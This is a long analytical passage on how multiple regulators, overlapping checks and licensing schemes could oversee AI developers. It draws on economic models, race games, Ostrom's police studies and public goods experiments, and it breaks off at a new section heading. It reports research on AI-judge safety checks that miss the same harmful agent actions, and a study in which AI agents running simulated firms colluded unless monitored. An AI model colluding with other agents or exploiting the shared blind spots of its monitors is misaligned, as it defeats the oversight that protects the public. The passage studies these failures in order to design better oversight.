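Even honest regulators can get in each other's way. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) models a manager who can work at cutting costs or divert money, for example by buying supplies from a friend's company at inflated prices. Two regulators together can detect more diversion than one, and they can also set targets for the firm's costs. If they coordinate fully, they get the best result the model allows. If they do not, they inspect more and set looser targets, and the manager always puts less effort into cutting costs. Diversion can rise or fall. In the paper's main example, it is higher than under a single regulator when the two share inspections but set payments separately, and lower when they do both separately. Similarly, two offices might inspect an AI developer's paperwork often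 but require too little of its AI models.

Caro Burnett and Carrasco contrast their result with a model by Fahad Khalil and colleagues, in which uncoordinated monitors inspect less. One reason for the difference is that the monitors in Khalil's model can substitute for each other, so each can rely on the other's work. Suppose, for example, that finding a fault is worth 10 to each of two agencies, whichever one finds it, and that an inspection costs 4. A single agency would always inspect. With two, each would rather the other did it. If they behave alike, each inspects 60% of the time, because the other's 40% chance of skipping makes the expected value of an inspection equal to its cost. The chance that nobody inspects is 16%, and with three agencies it rises to 25%. A legislature can avoid the problem by naming the agency that must inspect.

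In Martimort (1999), *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, adding a second regulator also reduces both the efficiency of production and the firm's profit. Martimort argues that governments have several regulators anyway because their ability to commit to future terms is limited. A firm expects tougher terms next year if it reveals low costs this year, so it keeps quiet about them. Laffont notes that regulators who do not coordinate may leave the firm more profit later, which makes it more willing to reveal information now.

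Splitting changes the mistakes that officials make as well. In a model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, also set out by Laffont, the effect depends on whether a project needs approval from both authorities or from either. Suppose each agency wrongly approves 20% of dangerous AI models and wrongly rejects 20% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for release | Share of dangerous models that pass | Share of safe models that pass |
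|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 20% | 80% |
| Both must approve | 4% | 64% |
| Either may approve | 36% | 96% |

With these error rates, requiring both approvals is better than accepting either one if the expected harm from dangerous models exceeds the expected benefit from safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, this means a dangerous release must do more than nine times as much harm as a safe release does good. That could be true of a model that helps people make weapons, but is unlikely for one that drafts medical notes. Developers who can choose their regulator effectively need approval from only one, whatever lawmakers intended.

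### Checks that miss the same faults

If three overlapping checks each miss 20% of faults and their errors are independent, the share of faults that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Suppose instead that half of each check's misses come from one shared cause, such as a falsified log on which all three rely. That cause hides 10% of faults from every check. Of the remaining 90%, each check misses about 11%, and about 0.14% are missed by all three. The total is about 10.1%, more than twelve times the figure for independent checks. A fourth check would lower it only to 10.0%, while halving the share of faults hidden by the shared cause would lower it to about 5.1%.

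The share of failures that come from a common cause, which reliability engineers call the beta factor, is one half in this example. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that audit other AI systems. If the auditors run on the same underlying model, the chance that they all miss a fault cannot fall below a certain level, however many auditors there are. The paper's audit protocol therefore maps who pays, hosts and can give instructions to each party, and requires an opinion signed by a named person with the authority to withhold it.

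The saving in Laffont's model comes from cases where both regulators hold the same proof. If their evidence always matched, neither could sell its silence, and the government would not need to offer rewards. But regulators with identical evidence would also miss the same problems, so a government should let two agencies see the same records if it is worried about bribery and different records if it is worried about error.

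Researchers have begun to measure how often AI safeguards fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One check applied fixed rules to the text of the action, and the others were language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, about the rate expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. By the common-cause arithmetic, a little under half of each judge's misses would have a shared source.

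Yang could not establish how far the judges miss the same cases because they share a flaw and how far because those cases are hard. Estimates of the part due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. A check's own accuracy also did not show how much it would add to the other checks. A larger set of rules cut the rule check's own misses by a fifth but caught none of the cases that all the judges had missed. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the checks. On one unfamiliar set of cases, the rules alone missed more than half.

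Using a different company's model as the second judge helps only somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the findings of two reviews overlapped by 52% when the same model did both and by 37% to 46% when different models did them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more similar as models become more capable. An authority that always buys the best available judges may therefore get judges that make similar errors.

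Voting among models does not necessarily correct their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. On average, models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Shared instructions can also be a common cause of failure. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used AI agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program and their programs still failed on the same inputs. Across a million tests of the agents' 48 programs, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the joint failures arose where the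 specification was hard or ambiguous, which suggests that a vague legal definition could lead every auditor to the same mistake. Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority vote, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked the same question about methods of making AI systems safe. If ten methods each fail one time in ten, they would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions that might defeat them. The cheap methods that fit today's way of training models, such as training on human ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. Methods with different weaknesses tended to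 cost more or produce less capable systems. The analysis, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, relies on argument, not experiments. It suggests that competition may push developers toward safeguards that fail together, because those are the cheapest.

### Five firms, one rule and a lax jurisdiction

A small game shows why competition has this effect. Five developers each decide whether to cut corners on safety. A firm that cuts corners gains 3 but lowers every firm's payoff by 1, including its own, because an accident damages trust in the whole industry. If m firms cut corners, each of them gets 3 − m and each careful firm gets −m.

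| Other firms that cut corners | This firm is careful | This firm cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |

Whatever the others do, a firm is 2 better off if it cuts corners. All five therefore cut corners and end at −2, although each would have ended at 0 if all had been careful. If four of them agreed to be careful and only the fifth cut corners, the four would each end at −1, which is better than −2. But each of the four could gain 2 by breaking the agreement.

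A common rule works if the expected penalty exceeds 2. If the authority catches every offender, a penalty of 2.5 is enough. If it catches one in five, the penalty must exceed 10, which may be more than a firm can pay. Overlapping checks therefore reduce the penalty a government needs, provided they do not miss the same offenders.

If one jurisdiction has no such rule, a firm can move there, which lowers its payoff by 1.5. The other governments always penalize cutting corners by 3. A firm that stays and cuts corners loses 1 compared with being careful, while one that moves and cuts corners gains 0.5, so all five move. Each ends at −3.5, worse than the −2 they would have had with no rule anywhere. Raising the penalty to 30 changes nothing, because no firm stays where it applies.

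A firm moves to a lax jurisdiction whenever moving costs less than the 2 it gains by cutting corners, which limits how strict other governments can be. If moving costs 1.5, they can keep the firms only by asking them to give up less than 1.5 each. This is a case of the second best, in which the right strictness depends on whom the regulator can reach. Governments can raise the cost of moving by applying their rule to any firm that sells in their market, wherever it trains its models. A firm could then escape the rule only by giving up those customers. Tinbergen's rule that each policy goal needs its own instrument applies here, because preventing evasion is a second goal.

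The game leaves out a lot by assuming that firms are identical, choose only once, and bear all the harm themselves. With only two firms, each would get a payoff of 1 if both cut corners, so the industry would have no reason to want a rule, though the public might. Real relocation is also rarely all or nothing. Banks, for instance, have sometimes changed their legal form instead of moving.

### Models of the AI race

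Race models add a prize for finishing first. Their conclusions depend heavily on the size of that prize, who suffers in a disaster and what each firm knows about its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that give up safety to gain speed, with a risk of disaster that depends on how careful the winner was. Adding teams could increase the danger, especially if taking risks mattered more than skill, and so could giving teams more information about one another's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. On this view, fewer developers would be safer, although a few large firms can also capture a regulator more easily.

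*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) starts from a model in which unsafe firms develop s times as fast as safe ones but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. The industry as a whole does better with safe firms if the chance of avoiding disaster is below 1/s, but firms that imitate their more successful rivals settle on safety only if that chance is below 1/(3s). If unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast, the industry is better off with safe firms once the risk of disaster passes 33%, but firms choose safety by themselves only above 78%. Regulation helps between these two levels, in the "dilemma zone". Below 33%, forcing firms to be safe leaves the industry worse off in this model.

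In that model a disaster harms only the firm that causes it, whereas recent work often assumes that everyone shares the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that adjust their speed continuously while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. In one pattern of behaviour, called the pacing profile, the firm behind always races. The firm ahead races until it is a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. When the two are level, both pause unless they are too far above the threshold, in which case both race. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, work on this setting shows that a perpetual race can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high, and that pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

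The two approaches have different implications for transparency. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, and a team that knows it is close to a rival is tempted to take more risk. In the pacing model, firms can observe and respond to each other, so one can slow down when the other does. Requiring developers to disclose their capabilities would therefore be more useful if each could also observe its rivals' restraint and respond to it.

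*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between a race and a moratorium. A country that races while its rival pauses improves its odds of winning by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ, where s is its level of safety, set at 0.85, and σ measures technological uncertainty. If the countries are equal, racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 73% when σ is 0.15, but only to 52% when σ is 1.5. Suppose, for illustration, that racing also brings a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing, and that the winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. With the lower uncertainty, racing against a paused rival is then worthwhile only if W exceeds about 0.55. With the higher uncertainty, it is never worthwhile. Countries that disagree about a moratorium may therefore disagree mainly about how much the winner would gain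 and how predictable the race is.

Waiting can also improve safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models safety knowledge as 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent waiting and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.1 a year, this reaches 18% after two years and 63% after ten. Each player weighs the gain in knowledge against the risk that the other moves first. The model has two identical players and a λ that neither can change. Its stated limitations are that a real race may include private firms and smaller states and that players could invest to learn faster.

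Experiments with people test some of these assumptions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a repeated game in which a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and about nine on average. Unsafe moves always earn more in that round, but they add to the risk that the company loses everything at the end. When frontier language models played such races, they followed more extreme policies than people did, so they are poor substitutes for human executives in these experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and players also responded to their opponent's previous move. A penalty that slows an offender down could therefore encourage more unsafe development, because it puts the firm behind.

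Most of these models assume that the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, points out that several AI products may coexist and that, unlike with nuclear weapons, many of the worst risks may fall first on the developers and their own users. Both points weaken the reason to race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. The competing sellers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value that its safety work creates for others. In the hospital case, competition could then improve AI scribes while leaving flaws in the underlying model, and a rule aimed at the provider would do more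 good than one that treated every firm alike.

### Licensed private regulators

All of these rules require people who can test the models, and governments struggle to hire them. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a solution in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Clark works at Anthropic, one of the firms the scheme would regulate. Under their proposal, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch between them. The regulators compete on cost and on how little they burden the company, while the government checks their results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

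Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a deadline for every frontier developer to hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license testers whose work justified high confidence that attackers could not get such help from the model. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise that judgment as methods improved. Hadfield and Clark expect the chance of profit to attract investment in testing tools that governments would not build themselves.

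Whether private regulators do good work depends on how they are paid. In Bova and colleagues' model, a diligent regulator spends 1 on good tools and detects 60% of unsafe firms, while a lazy one spends nothing and detects none. Companies can see which kind they face before they decide how careful to be. If the government pays every regulator the same and cannot tell them apart, laziness is more profitable. A "bounty" pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe firm. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from one that let an unsafe firm through. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn:

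| How AI companies behave | Bounty, diligent | Bounty, lazy | Vigilant, diligent | Vigilant, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is diligent | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under the bounty, a diligent regulator deters unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and loses money. As regulators learn to be lazy, companies find that they can be unsafe. Under vigilant payment, the regulator earns its fee by deterring unsafe behaviour. The first row shows a remaining weakness. When every company is safe, lazy regulators earn more than diligent ones, so regulators can become lazy and unsafe behaviour can return.

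Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a government that regulates directly and detects unsafe firms equally well. The government deterred more unsafe behaviour but restrained companies even when the benefits of speed outweighed the risks. Private regulators stopped investing in those cases, which the researchers count as an advantage. That advantage shrank when accidents harmed people outside the industry, and once the harm reached about a fifth of the social benefit of having AI sooner, overregulation was no longer an important concern.

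Vigilant payment assumes that the government eventually learns which unsafe firms a regulator missed. If it learns this only with probability v, a lazy regulator keeps the payment whenever the government doesn't find out, and diligence is worthwhile only if the payment exceeds 1/v. If the government discovers one missed case in four, the payment must exceed 4, compared with 1 if it discovers every case. The scheme therefore relies on incident reports, whistleblowers or the government's own monitoring to find missed cases. Bova and colleagues accordingly describe private and government regulation as complements.

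Another difficulty is that developers pay the regulators, so a regulator that wants a developer's business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around. If five regulators each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, a developer that tried them in turn would have a 67% chance of getting a pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists other ways to fund auditors, including insurers, levies on the industry and a pool managed by a regulator. It recommends none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also treats separating who pays from who evaluates as a condition of independence, and it discusses raising the money, dividing it and selecting the evaluators separately. Requiring developers to disclose every failed test would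 also make shopping around less useful.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among private regulators may fail if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be able to lose some. The frontier is close to this situation, so the scheme may suit the many hospitals and firms that deploy AI better than the few companies that train the largest models. They also point to two failures of delegated oversight. Credit rating agencies, which faced neither formal government oversight nor liability for their errors, misjudged risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The American aviation regulator, whose oversight was badly underfunded, relied on Boeing to certify much of its own work before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

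The scheme could also work across borders. In another of their examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for equal accuracy across demographic groups. Some audit the training data, some test the results statistically, and one uses panels of people. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company picks one that is licensed in the markets it wants to enter. Countries can keep different standards while companies deal with fewer regulators. But a country that licenses a careless regulator acts like the lax jurisdiction in the five-firm game, unless other countries refuse to accept that regulator's approval for products sold in their own markets.

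## Controlled comparisons from policing and the laboratory

Equations can show what several authorities would do if officials and firms behaved as the modeller assumes. To find out what they do in practice, researchers need similar places with different arrangements. From 1970, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University compared small and large police departments in American suburbs to test the case for many local authorities. Economists later built similar comparisons into laboratory games, and researchers have begun to run them on populations of AI agents.

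### Matched neighbourhoods

National commissions of the time proposed cutting the number of police departments in metropolitan areas by as much as 90%, or setting a minimum size of 10 to 50 officers. Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker (1976) pointed out in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* that none of the main proposals cited evidence for its claims.

Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks (1977), in *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing*, summarise the tests that followed. In Indianapolis the team chose three independent towns, each with 12,000 to 16,000 residents and 18 to 25 officers. They compared each town with an adjacent neighbourhood patrolled by the city force, which had more than 1,100 officers for nearly 500,000 people. All six areas were white, middle-class districts of single-family houses, so wealth and housing were unlikely to explain a difference in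 policing.

The researchers asked residents whether they had suffered a crime, whether the police had helped them, how quickly officers came and whether they followed up. They also asked for opinions, such as how well the police did their job and whether crime was rising. They preferred surveys to police records because departments count crimes differently and may change how they count once someone judges them by the figures.

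The city force did no better than the towns on any measure. The residents it served had suffered more crime, received less help and slower responses, and rated their police lower. Indianapolis spent $21.33 a head across the city, but the team estimated that only $10.72 a head went to policing the three neighbourhoods, against $12.76 in the towns. Residents of the towns paid 19% more and got better service, so the comparison does not show who had the better value.

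Other researchers repeated the design in Grand Rapids and Nashville and found the same advantage for small departments. Matched areas had almost the same rate of police stops, which counts against the suspicion that small departments are popular because they are lenient with local people. In Grand Rapids the small departments also spent less per head.

A larger study in St. Louis in 1972 compared 44 neighbourhoods and found that no size of police department did best on every measure. An above-average share of residents thought the police responded very rapidly in 79% of neighbourhoods with medium-sized departments (11 to 76 officers), 33% of those with ten officers or fewer, and 9% of those with more than 400. The smallest departments did best on equal treatment and on how few residents had suffered a crime. The largest did best on one question, with fewer of their residents knowing someone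 the police had mistreated. Costs rose with size, from $7–21 a head in the smallest departments to $19–52 in the largest.

The hardest test for small police departments was in the Chicago area, where Ostrom and Whitaker, in *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, compared two poor, independent Black villages, Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, with three similar neighbourhoods inside the city. Phoenix had four full-time officers and fifteen part-timers, who earned $1.60 an hour. One village lieutenant usually drove his own car on duty to save money. Chicago had more than 12,500 officers, a 31-week cadet programme and specialised detective units. It spent about $573,000 a year on policing each of the three neighbourhoods, compared with about $40,000 in each village.

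| Share of residents who | Villages | Chicago neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| suffered no crime in the past year | 75% | 74% |
| said that police arrived within five minutes | 60% | 48% |
| thought the police did not take bribes | 37% | 21% |
| thought the police treated everyone equally | 46% | 18% |
| thought the police looked out for the average citizen | 56% | 36% |

The gap in arrival times could easily be chance, because only 74 people answered that question. The gap in perceived equal treatment is far too large for that. The spending ratio of fourteen to one needs more care because it compares whole budgets and leaves out the detective and laboratory work that the county sheriff did for the villages. Whitaker and colleagues later described it as a ratio per head, which is right only if the neighbourhoods had about as many residents as the villages. Even if the ratio were much smaller,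 Chicago would still have paid more for service that residents rated no higher.

None of these comparisons assigned residents to police forces at random, and people who prefer a small town may also be more likely to praise its police. The team also expected small departments to do well, although it chose measures that gave large ones ample opportunity to do better. The studies covered few areas, and the Chicago researchers warned against generalising from five neighbourhoods to all Black neighbourhoods.

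Some evidence supports relying on residents' answers. In the National Institute of Justice's *Understanding Police Agency Performance*, a 1984 volume of follow-up studies, Roger Parks compared residents' and trained observers' accounts of the same encounters with officers and found high agreement. The reason for the small departments' advantage is less certain. Ostrom's team thought that small forces patrolled more, lost less information between layers of command and were easier for residents to reach. But in the same volume, Stephen Mastrofski found that giving officers small, permanent beats had little effect on how service-minded their behaviour was, except perhaps where violence was low. In a longer study, *Assessing the Influence of Organization on Performance*, Parks acknowledged that differences due to organisation may be modest, because income, housing and other conditions limit what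 any police force can achieve.

The studies found no sign that merging small departments into large ones would improve everyday policing, and several signs that merging would make it worse. They do not show that the smallest department is always best.

### What the departments shared

Small forces could do well partly because other organizations provided some services for them. Ostrom and her colleagues surveyed 80 metropolitan areas and found 1,454 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes. Only 11% of these agencies held suspects awaiting trial, 15% trained their own recruits and 8% ran their own crime laboratory. State agencies ran nearly half of the 83 laboratories that served the 80 areas. Regional academies, colleges and state agencies provided much of the training.

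Agencies that covered the same ground usually divided the work. A small town's police might patrol from eight in the morning until midnight, after which the county sheriff took over. State police often handled the motorways and left local streets to others. Detectives from different agencies tended to work together on a case, with local officers supplying contacts and background while specialists gathered the physical evidence. About nine agencies in ten gave or received emergency help across their boundaries. Half of those that did both had not signed a mutual aid agreement, which suggests that cooperation did not depend on one. After allowing for these arrangements, the team found very little duplication.

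Polycentric theory predicts this for services that suit areas of different sizes. Large departments fell behind in patrol. Those with more than 150 officers assigned 56% of them to it, while those with ten or fewer assigned nearly all. *Policing Metropolitan America* (Ostrom, 1977) reports that at ten in the evening, a typical department of five to ten officers had one on the street for fewer than 2,400 residents, while a typical department of more than 150 had one for over 4,200. Ostrom warned that these figures did not show that small departments protected people better, since nobody had measured what the extra patrols achieved. A later analysis in the 1984 volume compared clearance rates and patrols with spending and found that departments may be more efficient in areas that have more of them. The sample left out metropolitan areas that had 1.5 million people or more or crossed a state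 line.

Governments could divide the oversight of AI in a similar way. Hospital inspectors, labour offices and consumer agencies could each take complaints about the systems they already encounter, while one or two specialist institutes tested models for all of them. A health inspector needs to know how an AI scribe performs in a clinic but doesn't need a separate model-testing laboratory, just as Speedway, one of the Indianapolis towns, didn't need its own crime laboratory. The common-cause problem would remain, because a fault in the shared laboratory would affect every agency that relies on it.

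### Federal money and four consolidations

Ostrom's findings encouraged community policing, in which officers work closely with residents on local problems. However, Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, conclude from the research that community policing was generally ineffective and often did not last. They blame federal involvement, which they argue led local departments to put national priorities first, adopt military methods and neglect their partnerships with residents.

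Boettke, Palagashvili and Piano (2017), in *Federalism and the Police*, explain how money could cause this. In Charles Tiebout's theory of local government, a town's police serve its residents because the residents pay for them and can move away. Federal grants, equipment and a share of seized property give the police another source of income, with its own conditions. If an hour on local burglaries is worth 30 to a department and an hour on a federal drug campaign is worth 10, a grant that raises the second to 35 leads officers to switch, although the residents' wishes have not changed. This federal support began with a 1968 act on crime control and grew with the war on drugs and then counterterrorism.

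The argument preserves the theory by attributing its failures to an outside influence, and its proponents call their analysis preliminary. Community policing might have disappointed even without federal money. The COPS Office, the federal agency that funds community policing, argues that the approach should increase the effect of police on crime, but it has an interest in the answer. The mechanism still transfers to other regulators. Several AI authorities that depend on one funder may be legally independent and still attend to the same few dangers.

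A stronger challenge comes from places that consolidated their police. *A Multi-Site Assessment of Police Consolidation* (Wilson, Chermak and colleagues, 2018), funded by the US Justice Department, examined four cases. Two small departments in Minnesota had merged, several Pennsylvania communities had formed a regional force, and Compton, California, and Pontiac, Michigan, had each closed its department and paid the county sheriff to police the city.

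The study's results on crime and costs come from Compton, a poor city with a high crime rate. Compton had been spending $18.3 million on 130 officers, and in the first year of the contract it paid $12.0 million for 170. The study compared the city's crime figures from 1985 to 2012 with those of similar cities. Burglary fell 39% relative to them, while violent crime did not change noticeably. The police solved a larger share of every serious type of crime except homicide, although better record-keeping may account for part of that. Spending stayed 25% to 34% below its earlier level.

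Residents were less impressed. Of the 853 who answered a survey, those in the two contract cities were the least likely to express confidence in their police, and those in the merged Minnesota department were the most likely. This does not prove that contracts harm trust, because the researchers had no comparable survey from before the changes, at most a quarter of the people they approached in any community replied, and Compton had experienced far more crime than the Minnesota towns.

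Compton's gains fit Ostrom's findings better than they first appear to. The sheriff brought a crime laboratory, fingerprint processing and computer systems that gave patrol officers information on suspects and earlier calls. Most departments in the 80 metropolitan areas already obtained these services from someone else. Compton also kept its own council, which could judge the service and decline to renew the contract. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren had described the same arrangement in other Californian cities. For AI, the equivalent would be a small country that pays another country's institute to test models but decides for itself which models its hospitals may use.

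### Games in which groups choose their enforcer

Because the experimenter sets the rules, laboratory experiments can show what would have happened to the same people under another system, which police studies cannot. Most use a public goods game, in which each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and divides it equally among the players. The group earns most if everybody contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the tokens.

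In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had 84 participants choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Participants then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6. In the group with sanctions, members could then spend a token to reduce another member's tokens by three or increase them by one. Everyone saw what people in both groups had earned.

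Only about a third of players chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end nearly everyone had joined it and was contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other group had collapsed. A few punishers were enough because their combined penalty could exceed what a player saved by contributing nothing. In a group of ten, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets back only 3.2 of them, so contributing nothing saves 16.8. If six other players each spend one token on punishment, that player loses 18. Most players who switched to the group with sanctions raised their contributions at once, before anyone had punished them.

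Peer punishment does not always work so well. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), but their players could not choose their institution. In some cities, players punished others who had contributed more than they had, perhaps in revenge, and cooperation did not improve. Average contributions with punishment ranged from about 6 tokens of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. The same rule can produce very different results among people with different habits, so copying a system of mutual enforcement from one country or industry to another is risky.

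Central enforcement avoids feuds between players, but someone has to pay for it even when nobody misbehaves. Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2012) let players either punish others directly or pay in advance into a fund that punished on their behalf. Most chose the fund, but only when it also punished people who contributed to the shared pot and left others to pay for enforcement. Without that rule, a central enforcer loses its income to free riders. An international testing institute that depends on voluntary payments from governments would face the same problem.

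How the person with the power to punish is chosen also matters. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested this with 1,543 Ugandan farmers in *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (2011). A single monitor in each group could issue fines. Some groups elected their monitor, and others received one by lottery. Farmers cooperated more under an elected monitor, although both kinds had the same powers. The participants belonged to farming cooperatives and played for real money, so the setting was closer to their working lives than a university laboratory.

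These experiments show that cooperation usually fails when nobody can impose a penalty, and that the success of either peer or central enforcement depends on details such as who pays and who chose the enforcer. They do not show that peer enforcement works better than central enforcement in general.

### Populations of AI agents

Software agents let researchers repeat such experiments with the same participants under every rule. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models, using an adapted version of the game with a choice of institutions. Some models built up high cooperation and kept it, while others drifted or followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated notably less than some ordinary ones. Those models are now old, but the lasting result is that the same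 institution produced different outcomes with different models, much as it had with people in different cities.

*Institutional AI* (2026), by Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov, Federico Pierucci and colleagues, compared rules more directly. AI agents ran competing firms in a simulated market, where earlier work had found that they tended to collude. Some markets were ungoverned, some had a written ban on collusion, and some had public rules with a monitor that penalized signs of coordination. Across 90 runs of each arrangement, severe collusion occurred in 50% of the ungoverned runs and 5.6% of those with monitoring and penalties. The written ban alone made no reliable difference. This is a small, clear example of complementary instruments, since the ban had little effect without a way to detect and punish breaches. However, the researchers had designed the monitoring system themselves, and a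 simulated market offers fewer ways to hide collusion than a real one.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a much broader programme that is so far only a proposal. It would place matched populations of agents, with the same underlying models, tasks and resources, under different rules, using scientific research as the test case. One population might have to review others' papers before publishing its own, while another reviewed voluntarily. Reviewers might judge papers independently in one population and discuss them first in another. Experimenters could plant known errors in manuscripts and count how many each system caught. They would measure what the agents achieved separately from whether they stayed within the purposes people had set, because a rule could make a population more productive but less accountable.

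Törnberg also wants experiments that test rules in combination, because an incentive that sustains cooperation under one arrangement may encourage collusion under another. Such tests would ease the counting problem in Popper's method. Eight instruments can be combined in 256 ways, and a laboratory could run ten populations under each combination, or 2,560 in all.

None of these comparisons has yet produced published results. Törnberg designed, built and runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that applies several of the proposed principles. Agents' operators must earn credits by reviewing before they can submit, the rules are public and machine-readable, and a log records decisions. The journal shows that people can write such an institution as software, but without a matched comparison it cannot show that its rules work better than others.

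These tests can teach only a limited amount about agents or people because an operator can copy or replace an agent, but not a person. A bad reputation or a ban may therefore have no effect on an agent. For this reason, Törnberg places responsibility on the human or organisation that runs the agent and keeps a record of which model did the work. The race experiments also showed that results from agents do not automatically transfer to the executives who run AI firms.

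### From small towns to a few large developers

The police studies compared authorities, but much of the danger from frontier AI lies in the firms that authorities oversee. A badly run police force in Beech Grove mostly harmed local residents, who could vote out the council or move, whereas a badly supervised developer could harm people in every country. Most of those people could not vote for the developer's regulator, so the local feedback that made small departments responsive would be missing. That feedback does exist for AI tools with local effects, such as a hospital's scribe.

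Gürerk's experiment depends on the same containment. Players who left for the group without sanctions lost their share of the cooperators' pot, and their free riding hurt only others in that group. This let the institution with sanctions win by attracting members. But a developer that moves to a lenient jurisdiction may still sell worldwide and use published safety research, so competition need not favour the stricter institution.

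Catastrophic failures are also too rare to measure with a survey like the one in Chicago, where a quarter of residents had suffered a crime in the past year and a few hundred interviews gave a useful estimate. Suppose five frontier developers each had a 1% chance of a disaster every year under one system and a 0.5% chance under another. The chance of no disaster in ten years would be 61% under the first system and 78% under the second, so a decade without one would barely distinguish them. Regulators would have to compare more frequent events, such as near misses or faults that auditors find, and hope that these predict disasters.

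Mutual enforcement among developers has problems of its own. Players in the games saw exactly what each person had contributed, but developers hide most of their safety work from rivals. A firm might accuse a competitor to slow it down, much as some players in Herrmann's experiment punished high contributors. Competition law may also treat a joint boycott as a cartel. With only a handful of firms, losing one cooperative member would change the whole system, which would not happen in a metropolitan area with a dozen police forces.

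The Ugandan result could partly carry over to AI developers, because firms may comply more readily with an authority they regard as legitimate. But the farmers who elected a monitor also paid the fines and shared the pot. If developers chose their own regulator, they would pay the fines while the public carried most of the risk, so they might elect a lenient one. An election would have to include the people who bear the harm, and for a frontier model those people live under many governments.

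## Cross-country statistics from financial supervision

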